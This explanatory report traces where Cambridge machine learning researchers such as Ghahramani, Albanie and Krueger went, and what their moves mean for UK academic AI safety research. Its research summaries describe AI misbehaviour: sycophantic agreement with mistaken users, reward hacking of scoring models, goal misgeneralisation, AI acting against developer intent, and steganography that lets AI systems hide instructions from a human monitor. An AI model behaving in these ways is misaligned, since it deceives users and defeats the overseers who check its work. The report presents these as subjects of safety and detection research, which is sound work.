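# Where Cambridge's machine learning researchers go, and what their moves mean for academic AI safety research in the UK

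## The Cambridge groups, the employers, and what counts as leaving

Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) uses machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The University of Cambridge has trained and employed machine learning researchers for decades. Many of them now work at Google DeepMind and other companies, in the UK government's AI Security Institute, or at universities in Canada and the United States. Some had worked on AI safety, or were in a position to train students who would, so their moves affect how much safety research UK universities can still do. The size of that effect is hard to judge, partly because "leaving Cambridge" can mean a student who graduates and finds a job, a professor who resigns, or a professor who keeps the chair while working for a company.

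### Two departments and the people in them

Many of these researchers passed through the Machine Learning Group, which is part of the Department of Engineering rather than computer science. Its students take a PhD in Engineering, according to the University of Cambridge's *PhD Programme in Advanced Machine Learning*, a 2020 guide for applicants. On the University of Cambridge's *About Us* page, the group says it is strongest in Bayesian methods. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to several possible explanations of the data and revises them as more data arrive, so its uncertainty can be measured.

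The group is one half of the Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory. The other half studies how brains learn, using mathematical models and experiments with robotic and virtual reality equipment, according to the University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* page. The laboratory is part of Information Engineering, one of the department's six divisions, which also includes groups that work on speech, computer vision and control. The university says the division has 35 University Teaching Officers (academics whose posts require both teaching and research), but then lists 39 people. Online staff lists are imprecise evidence, and they make up much of the evidence on who has left.

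The Department of Computer Science and Technology is a separate body within the same School of Technology, according to the University of Cambridge's *About the School of Technology*. It was called the Computer Laboratory until October 2017, and older career records use that name. It has about 180 doctoral students, by the university's count, which makes it much larger than the Machine Learning Group, and it has its own machine learning staff. One of them, the associate professor Ferenc Huszár, is also on the university's public list of the Machine Learning Group's former members, so treating everyone on that list as a loss to Cambridge would overstate the losses.

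Professors and other permanent academics run the research groups. They lecture, apply for grants and supervise doctoral students. Postdoctoral researchers already hold a doctorate and work on fixed-term contracts, often paid from a professor's grant. Doctoral students in the Machine Learning Group usually stay three to four years. A few belong to a joint programme with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, and spend about a year at the other institution. Hernández Lobato (2025), in *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*, put the whole group at about 40 researchers.

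The Machine Learning Group and the department's speech and vision groups jointly run an eleven-month master's course, the MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence. The University of Cambridge normally expects an overall mark of 70 per cent from students who want to go on to a PhD. It says the course also prepares students for "leading roles in industry", so a graduate who joins a company is following one of the paths the university intended.

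### Safety research and alignment research

Technical safety research is research in computer science, engineering or mathematics that aims to make AI systems reliable, secure and faithful to what people intend. It includes uncertainty quantification, which aims to make a system's stated confidence trustworthy. If a program that reads medical scans reports 90 per cent confidence in each of a thousand diagnoses, about 900 of them should be right. If only 700 are, a doctor who trusts the figure will skip checks that patients needed. The University of Cambridge's *Fully-funded PhD position (Oct 2026 start)* advertises a doctoral place in the Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory that will probably be on uncertainty quantification. A company, MediaTek Research UK, pays for the place.

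Alignment research is the part of technical safety research concerned with making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a chatbot by asking people to score its answers and reinforcing those that score well. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so the chatbot may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong, which nobody intended. An alignment researcher would measure how often the chatbot agrees with mistaken users and look for a training method that favours true answers.

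Safety research has no clear boundary with the rest of machine learning, so any count of "safety researchers" depends on the definition used. Bayesian methods are directly relevant to the medical example, yet most people who develop them would describe themselves as statisticians or machine learning researchers. Among the 39 entries on the Information Engineering staff list, only Adrian Weller's includes reliability or interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs), though six entries list no topic. The division's safety researchers are a handful of people under a narrow definition and much of the Machine Learning Group under a broad one.

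### Where people go

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a Cambridge researcher can join any of them without leaving the UK. Many other companies also hire from Cambridge. Microsoft Research, for example, has a laboratory in the city, but a move there is weak evidence of how strongly frontier developers attract researchers.

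The government also employs researchers in this field, at a body that has changed its name three times. It was announced in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the first publicly backed institute of its kind. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for science and technology, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. AISI stands for both names, and a career record that gives "AI Safety Institute" for 2024 and "AI Security Institute" for 2025 describes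 one job. AISI tests AI models, partly in cooperation with the companies that build them. Its staff can do technical safety research full time, but it is not a university and awards no doctorates.

UK universities lose a researcher when someone leaves Cambridge for Google DeepMind in London, even though that person stays in the country. They also lose one when someone takes a professorship in Toronto and remains an academic. When a former member of the Machine Learning Group such as Yarin Gal teaches at Oxford, Cambridge has lost a researcher but UK universities as a whole have not.

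### Four kinds of move

A **full departure** is a move in which the researcher gives up the Cambridge post. The researcher stops teaching there, and the department can eventually fill the vacancy, possibly with someone who works on another subject. Among doctoral students, the loss falls mainly on those who have not yet applied. According to the students' union's *SAS guide to managing supervisor issues 2025* (Cambridge SU, 2025), a supervisor who leaves can often continue supervising from outside, and a student who needs a replacement may look in other departments. Taking on new students is harder. Under the University of Cambridge's *Supervisor eligibility (doctoral students)* guidance, which predates 2018 because it refers to a funding council that closed that year, a student whose principal supervisor works for another university or an industrial partner must also have a Cambridge supervisor.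 Principal supervisors should also normally be in a position to remain in Cambridge.

The university holds a research grant, and the professor leads the work. Under the rules of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, set out in *Requesting a change to your project*, the grant can move with its leader if both organisations agree. Otherwise, the university can appoint a new leader or end the project early. A fellowship, which funds a named person, normally cannot pass to anyone else. Money from the university itself, such as a start-up fund for a new professor, usually stays behind, according to Dementia Researcher, a careers site for scientists. A professor who moves to another university may therefore take a large project along, but when a professor resigns, Cambridge may keep the money if a colleague can lead the work.

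A **dual post** is a university appointment that someone holds alongside a job at a company or in government. The second job can have almost no effect on the person's university work, or it can displace almost all of it. Carl Rasmussen is a professor in the Machine Learning Group and head of the laboratory. *Carl Edward Rasmussen*, his own page, also lists him as chief scientist and chairman of Secondmind, a Cambridge AI company. He teaches on the MPhil and was among the supervisors open to doctoral applicants in November 2025. Zoubin Ghahramani is also a professor in the group, and Hernández Lobato's advertisement names him among its members, but he was not one of the seven supervisors whom applicants could choose. Someone hoping to start a PhD could not tell this difference from a staff list.

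Who pays for temporary leave depends on its form. Cambridge academics earn one term of sabbatical for every six they serve. On sabbatical they keep full pay and do research, but may not teach, examine or do administration. Secondment means working for another organisation at its request, with the host covering the salary. The University of Cambridge's *Leave* guidance gives governments and commercial companies as examples of hosts. According to its summary of leave rules, the university puts the stipend it saves into an account controlled by the head of department, mainly to pay for replacement cover. In principle, the department loses no money. A substitute on a two-year contract can give the lectures, but could hardly take on a doctoral student for four years when the university expects principal supervisors to stay.

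Leave also needs permission from the Faculty Board, the committee that oversees a subject's academic affairs. Under the University of Cambridge's *Leave from Established Offices* rules, the university must stop sponsoring a staff member's visa if they take more than four weeks of unpaid leave, with exceptions for parental leave and long illness. They then need a new visa before returning to work. The rule does not apply to staff on other visas. For researchers on sponsored visas, it makes trying out a job elsewhere much closer to resigning.

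Long leave can amount to the same arrangement as a dual post. The group's 2020 guide for applicants stated that Ghahramani was on academic leave and not taking new students. An advertisement with a December 2024 deadline, preserved in ResearchTweet's *Fully Funded PhD in Advanced Machine Learning at University of Cambridge*, has the same sentence. Somebody may have copied it from year to year without checking, but the list of supervisors beside it had changed. If the sentence was accurate both times, the leave was no longer temporary in practice for applicants.

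A **graduate's first job** is the most common move and the easiest to misread. Doctoral students are expected to leave when they finish, and their supervisors can then take new ones. Their departure doesn't interrupt teaching or leave a grant without a leader. The university may lose a future academic, since it will hire lecturers from today's graduates, but that loss takes years to appear. Postdoctoral researchers fall between this case and a full departure. They give up a post when they go, but the contract would have ended anyway, so it makes sense to record their rank and keep them separate from professors who resign.

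### What UK universities stand to lose

UK academic capacity here means what UK universities can do in technical safety research. Its five parts are supervisors, doctoral places, research output, computing and funding. A researcher's move can reduce one without affecting the others.

The number of supervisors is the simplest measure to count, but the total can mislead. The Machine Learning Group named four supervisors to applicants in 2020 and seven in 2025. Between those years it gained and lost David Krueger, who works on alignment. The University of Cambridge listed him among the academics taking students for October 2023, but he is not on the equivalent list for October 2025 in its *Postgraduate Studies*. A department can add engineers who study vision or weather and still have fewer people able to supervise a thesis on alignment, which only a count by subject would show.

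Supervisors' time may limit the number of doctoral places at Cambridge more than money does. In its 2020 guide, the group told applicants that it had to turn away many excellent candidates, "even some who have funding". The most likely reason is a shortage of supervisors' time, in which case losing a supervisor does more damage than the salary suggests. Companies also add places, as MediaTek's sponsorship shows, so industry can increase the number of places as well as reduce it.

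Research output means papers, along with the software and datasets that other researchers use. It lags behind the moves, because work begun in Cambridge may appear a year or two after its author has left. A researcher with a dual post may also list both affiliations on one paper. Computing means access to the specialised chips on which researchers train and test large models. A professor who resigns doesn't take the chips, so computing is more plausible as a reason for moving than as something lost when researchers move.

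Funding, which covers grants, fellowships and studentships, can be concentrated around a few people. Turner's website, *Rich Turner*, lists over £30 million of funding as a principal or co-investigator. The total includes projects he shared with others, so he would not take all of it with him if he left. He also leads Cambridge's part of a national research hub on probabilistic AI, and he has directed the MPhil and co-directed a doctoral training centre on environmental risk. A university that lost a professor with a similar record would need to fill several roles, not only the professorship.

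## Career records: senior staff who took posts at companies

Since 2016, Zoubin Ghahramani has combined a Cambridge professorship with senior jobs at Uber and then Google. Samuel Albanie left a Cambridge assistant professorship and now works at Google DeepMind. Applicants for a PhD in the Machine Learning Group could not choose either of them as a supervisor in 2025, though a comparison of staff lists would count only Albanie as a loss.

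### Ghahramani at Uber and Google

Ghahramani came to Cambridge from University College London in about 2005. He already had a second university post, at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Zoubin Ghahramani joins the Department*. He kept that post until 2012, so he was used to dividing his time between employers before he worked for a company.

In 2014 Ghahramani and three colleagues founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning start-up. Uber bought it in 2016 and turned it into Uber AI Labs. He became co-director of the lab and later Uber's chief scientist, as Yuan reported for the AI news site Synced in September 2020.

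He kept a large role at Cambridge for at least part of that time. He was still leading the Machine Learning Group while he worked for Uber, according to MITCNC's *Zoubin Ghahramani PhD ' 95*, a short biography for MIT alumni. C2D3's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, an undated profile from a Cambridge data science centre, also lists him as liaison director for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the effects of AI. St John's College, Cambridge's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani* describes him as a college lecturer who teaches parts of the undergraduate engineering course related to his research. The college's page still gives Uber as his employer, so it is evidence of teaching only before September 2020.

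Uber announced about 6,700 job cuts in May 2020 and said that it would wind down the AI laboratory. On 1 September Ghahramani announced that he was leaving, and later that month he joined the leadership of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. He did not give the laboratory's closure as a reason, though the timing suggests it was one. He wrote that he was excited to join Google's machine learning community, and Yuan quoted him as saying that the job was "in addition to my ongoing academic position". He led Google Brain from 2021 until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind. He has since been vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and the Royal Society's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS* lists that title alongside his Cambridge chair.

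His long academic leave from Cambridge had begun by 2020, but its exact start date is not public. He may have stopped taking students while still at Uber, so it would be wrong to blame Google for the lost supervision. He ran a research group during at least some of his years at Uber, which shows that a senior company job need not end a professor's work at a university.

### A public fellowship alongside a Google job

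On 30 July 2021 UKRI, the public research funder, named Ghahramani one of its first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. UKRI gave his project £2.6 million, and four companies, including the self-driving car developer Wayve, promised another £1.45 million, according to the University of Cambridge. Ferenc Huszár, of the computer science department, joined as co-investigator.

The project aims to make AI systems more robust, meaning that they keep working when conditions change. A driving system trained on dry roads may misjudge its stopping distance in snow. A robust system would adjust, or at least detect that its estimate was unreliable and slow down. This is technical safety research under a broad definition, though little of it would count as alignment research.

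UKRI stated in *Global leaders named as Turing AI World Leading Researcher Fellows* that Ghahramani would hold the fellowship while continuing to work at Google. Lynn Gladden, who ran the research council in charge of the scheme, said the fellowships would help the UK with "retaining our own world-leaders". In Ghahramani's case, the UK retained a research programme in his name but not a full-time professor.

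The programme has created work in Cambridge. In December 2024, more than four years after Ghahramani joined Google, the University of Cambridge (2024) advertised for a researcher, paid from the fellowship, to lead technical work on cooperation between people and AI. But a researcher on a fixed-term contract would not normally be a doctoral student's principal supervisor, so the dual post has brought Cambridge funding and research output without new doctoral places in this period.

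How much UK universities gained overall is less clear. Had Ghahramani not applied, UKRI would probably have offered the money to another academic, perhaps one with time for students. Despite his connections, he was promised less than half the average amount from companies and other partners. They promised the five fellows £15.7 million in total, or about £3.1 million each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, and £1.45 million of that was for his fellowship.

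He has also continued to publish on subjects close to his Cambridge work. Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani* lists two papers from these years, compared with a career total of about 300. The 2021 paper is about deep Gaussian processes, a kind of Bayesian model that takes a lot of computation to train. The researchers found a way to set one up so that its calculations match those of an ordinary neural network. They could then train the network by standard methods and start the Bayesian model from the result, which made the Bayesian model's training faster and more accurate. One co-author, Carl Henrik Ek, had recently joined Cambridge's computer science department.

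The 2022 paper introduced Plex, a set of additions that make large pretrained models more reliable. The team tested models on 11 types of task across 36 datasets. Some tasks measured whether a model could recognise an object unlike anything in its training data, and others whether it withheld answers when it should. Yarin Gal of Oxford, a former member of the Machine Learning Group, co-wrote the paper. UK academics were therefore still working with Ghahramani, even if new doctoral students could not.

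The Department of Engineering still listed Zoubin Ghahramani as Professor of Information Engineering in March 2026. Its profile page, the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, mentions Google only as one of several companies he has collaborated with and gives his publication count as just over 200, so the text is probably many years old. The page is therefore poor evidence of how he spends his time now, though it is good evidence that he holds the title.

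Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes to Google DeepMind's leadership on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Jeff Dean, who had publicly welcomed Ghahramani to Google in 2020, left to start a company. All three were senior to Ghahramani, and there is no public sign that his post changed with theirs.

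### Albanie's move into alignment research

Albanie worked on computer vision, which develops programs that interpret images and video. He has left Cambridge entirely and is now a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. He describes his Cambridge job in the past tense in *Samuel Albanie*, a profile for MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research.

The date Albanie joined Google DeepMind is harder to establish. Filan (2025) interviewed him in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, shortly after the company released a long paper on safety in April 2025. Albanie said he had been writing part of the paper "late last year", so he had almost certainly joined by the end of 2024 and could have joined well before that.

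In the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Albanie*, Albanie argues that AI may continue to improve, that failures of more powerful technology have worse consequences, and that some researchers should work on reducing the risk. He was interested in the mismatch between how developers train large models and what users want from them, and in whether models could learn to manipulate people. He gives these as reasons to work on safety, which he could have done at a university, and not as reasons for leaving Cambridge.

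He now works on scalable oversight, which deals with a weakness in training AI on people's scores for its answers. Such training works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model rewrote the security code of a large program, for example, a reviewer might need a month to check every line. A busy reviewer would approve the code if it looked sound, so the training would reward code that looks sound whether or not it is.

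Scalable oversight gives a human reviewer help, usually from other AI systems. In debate, a well-known method, two models argue opposite sides before the reviewer, who acts as judge. If one model points to the line of code that exposes users' passwords, the reviewer can check that line instead of the whole program. The better argument may not always win, which is one of the problems researchers in this field study.

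*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper Albanie discussed with Filan, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for this and related problems. Albanie is one of 23 core contributors among its 30 authors. The paper deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that at least matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It identifies four sources of severe harm: people who misuse AI, AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, AI that causes harm by mistake, and interactions among many people and systems where no single one is at fault. The plan covers the first two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that harm from interactions often calls for new norms or institutions, which one developer cannot create.

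They propose three steps in training to prevent AI from defying its developer. Developers first obtain reliable judgements of the model's behaviour, with AI assistance where people alone would fail. Albanie told Filan that the target is the judgement a person would reach if they understood the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think. Such judgements would be very expensive, so the second step is to get as much training as possible out of each one. The third is to make sure the good behaviour carries over to situations the training did not cover. Filan objected that the last two steps are hard to separate, since both concern how to train the model, and Albanie accepted the point. If training fails, monitoring and limits on the model's access to other systems are meant to contain the damage.

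Albanie contributed mainly to the section on the plan's assumptions. One assumption is that AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models before building a much stronger one. Progress could still be fast, though. If AI systems took over most AI research, ten years' worth of effort might fit into one, and developers would have the same number of warnings with far less time to act on them. Albanie said that working through this argument had led him to put more of his own research into the fastest scenarios. He was learning about protecting models from theft and thinking about tools to help people allocate resources when events move quickly.

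The paper is public, so students and academics anywhere can build on it. It lists uncertainty estimation, a long-standing strength of Cambridge's Bayesian researchers, among the techniques that could make the other safeguards work better. A doctoral student could work on this without joining a company, but would need a supervisor, and Albanie is no longer available. His MATS profile suggests that he may still help to train newcomers outside the university system.

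Albanie's move was a smaller loss to alignment research than his current job title implies, unless he would have built a group in the subject if he had stayed at Cambridge. His academic field was computer vision, and he worked on Google DeepMind's safety plan after he moved. The university lost a teacher, a supervisor and someone with a stated interest in safety.

### Hiring after Albanie left

A replacement for Albanie would most likely join the Information Engineering division, which has been hiring. Cambridge had posted a notice online for a *University Assistant Professor in Machine Learning* by February 2025, and it advertised a post with the same title on 23 July, with a September deadline. The first search may have failed, or the division may have wanted to hire two people.

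The teaching duties are the reason to think this job is Albanie's old one. The new lecturer would teach third- and fourth-year modules in machine learning, computer vision and probabilistic modelling, according to *University Assistant Professor in Machine Learning*, a notice from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. But the post is in the Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory, and the research areas are machine learning, decision making and deep learning. The department had also lost David Krueger, the alignment researcher, and could have been replacing him or expanding.

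A second permanent job is closer to Albanie's present interests. In July 2025 Cambridge sought an assistant professor in responsible machine learning, a post shared between Engineering and the Leverhulme Centre. C2D3's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* lists AI safety as one possible research area, along with ethical use, fairness, and explainability and interpretability. Candidates needed to work on only one of these, so an expert on fairness in lending decisions would have met the description. Two permanent openings in a year are good evidence that the department was trying to hire, but they do not establish that it replaced Albanie or gained a supervisor in alignment.

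For a department, a full departure has one advantage over long leave, because the post can be filled. While Ghahramani keeps his chair, Cambridge cannot appoint anyone else to it, and temporary cover is a poor substitute for a long-term supervisor. For supervision alone, a resignation followed by a good appointment may be better for a university than a decade-long dual post.

### Other senior staff with company posts

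Unlike Ghahramani, Carl Rasmussen was still open to doctoral applicants in late 2025 while holding his posts at the AI company Secondmind. Neil Lawrence, who came to Cambridge from Amazon, is a professor of computer science and also chief scientist at the company Trent AI. Outside machine learning, the philosopher Henry Shevlin took a job at Google DeepMind from May 2026 while continuing to teach and do research part-time at Cambridge, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

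| Researcher | Cambridge post | Company posts | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Professor of Information Engineering; arrived about 2005, on leave by 2020, still listed in March 2026 | Geometric Intelligence, co-founder, 2014; Uber, 2016–2020; Google Brain, 2020–2023; Google DeepMind, since 2023 | Dual post with long leave |
| Samuel Albanie | Assistant professor, probably until 2024 or earlier | Google DeepMind, by late 2024 | Full departure |
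| Carl Rasmussen | Professor; open to doctoral applicants in November 2025 | Secondmind, chief scientist and chairman; start date unconfirmed | Dual post |
| Neil Lawrence | DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, appointed 2019 | Trent AI, chief scientist; start date unconfirmed | Dual post, after a move into Cambridge |

Three of the four kept their Cambridge posts, but these cases can't show how common that is among senior staff who join companies. Dual posts are easier to find, because the person remains on a university website and often advertises both jobs. Someone who resigned ten years ago may have disappeared from every Cambridge page. Dual posts can also be missed, since the Department of Engineering's profile of Ghahramani does not list Google as his employer. Calculating a rate would require a list of everyone who held a senior post during a fixed period, including those who never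 left and those who went to other universities.

Career records are better evidence of the order of events than of what someone would have done otherwise. Ghahramani won his largest known public grant of this period after he had joined Google, which counts against the idea that a company job shuts an academic out of UK research funding. Without the Google job, he might have returned to Cambridge full time when Uber closed its laboratory, in which case the dual post deprived the university of a supervisor. He might equally have resigned his chair to work for another company, in which case the dual post kept a research programme at Cambridge.

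## Career records: alignment researchers who went to Canada and the United States

David Krueger ran an alignment lab at Cambridge from June 2021 until September 2024. Two months later he joined the University of Montreal, where he had been a student. Samuel Albanie did his best-known alignment work after leaving Cambridge, but Krueger was already training people in alignment when he resigned, so Cambridge lost an active supervisor in the subject. The UK lost him too, though he initially stayed in academic research because he moved to another university.

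### A new lab in 2021

Krueger studied deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, at Montreal from 2013 to 2021. One of his supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the field. In 2018 he interned on DeepMind's safety team. Cambridge then hired him as an assistant professor in the Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future, agreed to support him before he arrived. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, explained why in the fund's *May 2021* report. He thought only one academic lab in the world, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of technical safety researchers. Doctoral students who wanted to work on safety often ended up in labs that studied something else. Gleave had even advised applicants to put a programme's quality ahead of whether it covered the topics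 they cared about.

He expected a graduate of a safety lab to save six months to a year of reading and thinking that other graduates would have to do after their PhDs. The largest benefit, and one of the least certain, was that a Cambridge lab might attract people from outside effective altruism, the philosophical movement that had influenced many safety researchers. A student who came to Cambridge for machine learning, or a senior colleague, might become interested in safety after meeting Krueger's group.

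Gleave also said the lab might matter less than he hoped, because more senior safety researchers were graduating and looking for faculty jobs, so supervision might soon stop being scarce. He thought the grant barely worth making on its short-term effects alone. Krueger's departure likewise did less damage if other UK supervisors in alignment had appeared by 2024.

### How the lab paid for its work

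Krueger's CV lists four grants for his Cambridge research, all from private funders and worth $2.33 million in total. The funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants on behalf of donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Amount on Krueger's CV | Funder's own record |
|---|---|---|
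| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | $250,000 over four years, from April 2021 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | $200,000 in 2021, with up to $120,000 to be repaid |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | $1,000,000 recommended in 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Krueger named as a recipient in April 2022, with no individual amount |

The third row is probably correct, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from Tallinn for the group, $120,000 more than the CV. The Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Krueger, so that the two would share the cost. Adding up the full amounts that the funders announced would therefore count that $120,000 twice.

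The largest grant is the hardest to check, because Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names 24 recipients but gives only the programme's total of $16.6 million, not the amount each received. Krueger was the only named recipient at a UK university. His grant came under "truthful and honest AI", which covers research on getting models to give true answers rather than merely convincing ones.

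The group also received smaller sums. Open Philanthropy recommended $140,050 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers with hiring and purchases, to support its work with Krueger. Open Philanthropy also gave £5,000 directly to Usman Anwar, one of Krueger's students.

Private money suited a new lab because it could arrive quickly. Cambridge had offered Krueger his job after many of that year's student funding deadlines, and international students had few other sources of funding. He could use the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to make offers to applicants who soon had to answer competing universities. He also planned to spend some of it on computing, which his new department lacked.

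The disadvantage was that much of the funding had been raised for one person's research. Open Philanthropy's first grant was due to last until about April 2025, seven months after Krueger left. It had gone to the university through Cambridge in America, its American fundraising arm. Cambridge may already have used up the money, or it may have spent the remainder on his students or transferred it with him. Neither side has said publicly which happened.

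### What the students worked on

Krueger had seven doctoral students by January 2023, when Trazzi published extracts from an interview with him as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (2023). He disliked the word "agenda" for his research. He hired people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, put them together and saw what happened. The students largely chose their own directions, which may have made it easier for them to continue without him on site.

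An early result concerned goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. Lauro Langosco, one of the students, was first author of the 2022 paper, which CIFAR's *David Krueger* page lists among its selected publications. In one experiment, the researchers trained a program on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training had always led it to the coin.

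Another project dealt with scoring models, which learn to predict which answers people will like. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots. If training continues long enough, the chatbot starts to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. Usman Anwar and three co-authors, including Krueger, found that using several scoring models together could reduce the problem, because when one model overrates an answer, the others may not.

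With 41 co-authors, Anwar also led a survey of more than 150 pages on the safety of large language models. It describes 18 basic challenges and more than 200 specific research questions. A new student at any university could pick a thesis topic from it, so some of the lab's value doesn't depend on where its members now work.

Counting only doctoral students understates the lab's role in training researchers. Thomas Bush became a research assistant in the group after taking Cambridge's MPhil in machine learning. He and Anwar jointly led a study of a game-playing program that nobody had explicitly designed to plan ahead. The team found that the program had learned to form plans internally and that these plans affected which moves it chose. ICLR, a leading conference, selected the paper for a talk in 2025. Bush has since left Cambridge but remains in UK academia as a doctoral student at Oxford.

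The lab also drew people from abroad. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Karim Abdel Sadek, a master's student in Amsterdam, as an intern at the lab. Alan Chan became a visiting researcher at Cambridge while he was a doctoral student at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Krueger later joined, according to Bennett School's *Alan Chan*. In 2023 Chan led a 20-author paper on the harms of AI systems that act with growing independence. His co-authors included Krueger, two of Krueger's students and Adrian Weller of Cambridge.

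The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in its write-up *David Krueger*, credits the 2021 grant with helping the lab produce publications "widely regarded as pioneering". The team that runs the fund also made the grant, so this is not an independent assessment. Papers accepted by anonymous reviewers at competitive conferences are better evidence of the lab's quality.

### Montreal, then a campaign group

Krueger became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal in November 2024 and is a member of Mila. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs the national AI chairs programme, confirms the new post and describes the Cambridge one as past. Krueger's page on the Computational and Biological Learning Lab site still lists the Cambridge post.

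His CV lists a 2025 appointment to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, worth 1,150,000 Canadian dollars, and a professorship from IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, worth 500,000 Canadian dollars. Together they come to about 1.2 million US dollars, roughly half the total of his Cambridge grants. The awards and grants may cover different periods and costs, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which university supported him better, and it doesn't show why he moved.

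The sources of funding differ more clearly: Krueger's four Cambridge grants all depended on private donors who cared about AI risk, while the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are part of Canada's national AI strategy. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* states that the programme exists to recruit leading researchers to Canada and support those already there, with stable funding for their research and teaching. CIFAR renewed the chairs of eight other Mila members when it appointed Krueger. The UK's Turing AI fellowships, one of which went to Zoubin Ghahramani, have a similar purpose.

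He also has funding from Schmidt Sciences, an American foundation, for a project on a problem with the tests that developers use to measure AI models. The foundation's page, *David Krueger*, calls it "semantic test set contamination". For example, a model's training data might include a maths question from a test, with the names and wording changed. A search for exact copies would miss it, yet the model could do well on the test partly because it had seen the question before. Krueger's CV lists the award at $300,000 and dates it to 2024, the year he moved.

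Krueger was a full-time academic in Canada only briefly. On 7 November 2025 he announced a nonprofit called Evitable. His launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, gives its mission as informing and organising the public about the large-scale risks of AI and ending the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Idealist's *Evitable* places the organisation in Berkeley, California. The note introducing his January essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), identifies him as Evitable's founding chief executive. He is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students.

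Montreal has therefore only partly gained the supervisor Cambridge lost. Krueger has a chair, a research budget and a title there, but an applicant who hoped to start a PhD with him in 2026 would have been turned away, much as Ghahramani's would-be students were at Cambridge. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists one current doctoral student. If Krueger had stayed at Cambridge and founded Evitable anyway, the university might well have lost his supervision too, but only for the year.

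David Krueger still has some connection with training researchers. MATS lists him, with his Montreal title, as a mentor in its safety research programme (*David Krueger*). Such mentoring can introduce a newcomer to the field, but it lasts months rather than the years a PhD takes, and it doesn't lead to a degree.

### The students who stayed at Cambridge

Krueger's students continued their doctorates at Cambridge after he left. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov was still there in January 2026, working on AI safety with Krueger and Rich Turner, a professor in the Machine Learning Group. Anwar was in his final year there in April 2026 and named Krueger as his supervisor. Under the university's rules he presumably also has a Cambridge supervisor, but he does not name one. Turner is the only Cambridge academic publicly identified as sharing supervision of Krueger's students.

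Turner also co-wrote a 2025 paper with Krasheninnikov and Krueger. They found that a language model's internal activity carries a record of the order in which it learned things. The paper was a runner-up for a workshop prize. Krasheninnikov and Krueger also contributed to a 2025 study of probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The team used probes to pick out high-stakes conversations, so that a slower check that takes more computing power could be reserved mainly for those.

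Anwar has found other collaborators in the university. In 2026 he and Julianna Piskorz led a paper on steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Two AI systems might use it to send each other instructions that a human monitor can't see. Their method measures how much more a message helps its intended recipient do a task than it helps the monitor, and a large gap suggests that something is hidden. The co-authors include Krueger and Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who was not part of Krueger's lab.

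The students' funding helped to protect them. Anwar has fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute's page *Usman Anwar* dates its fellowship to 2022. A student with a personal fellowship does not depend on the supervisor's grants for a salary, although someone still has to advise the student and pay for computing.

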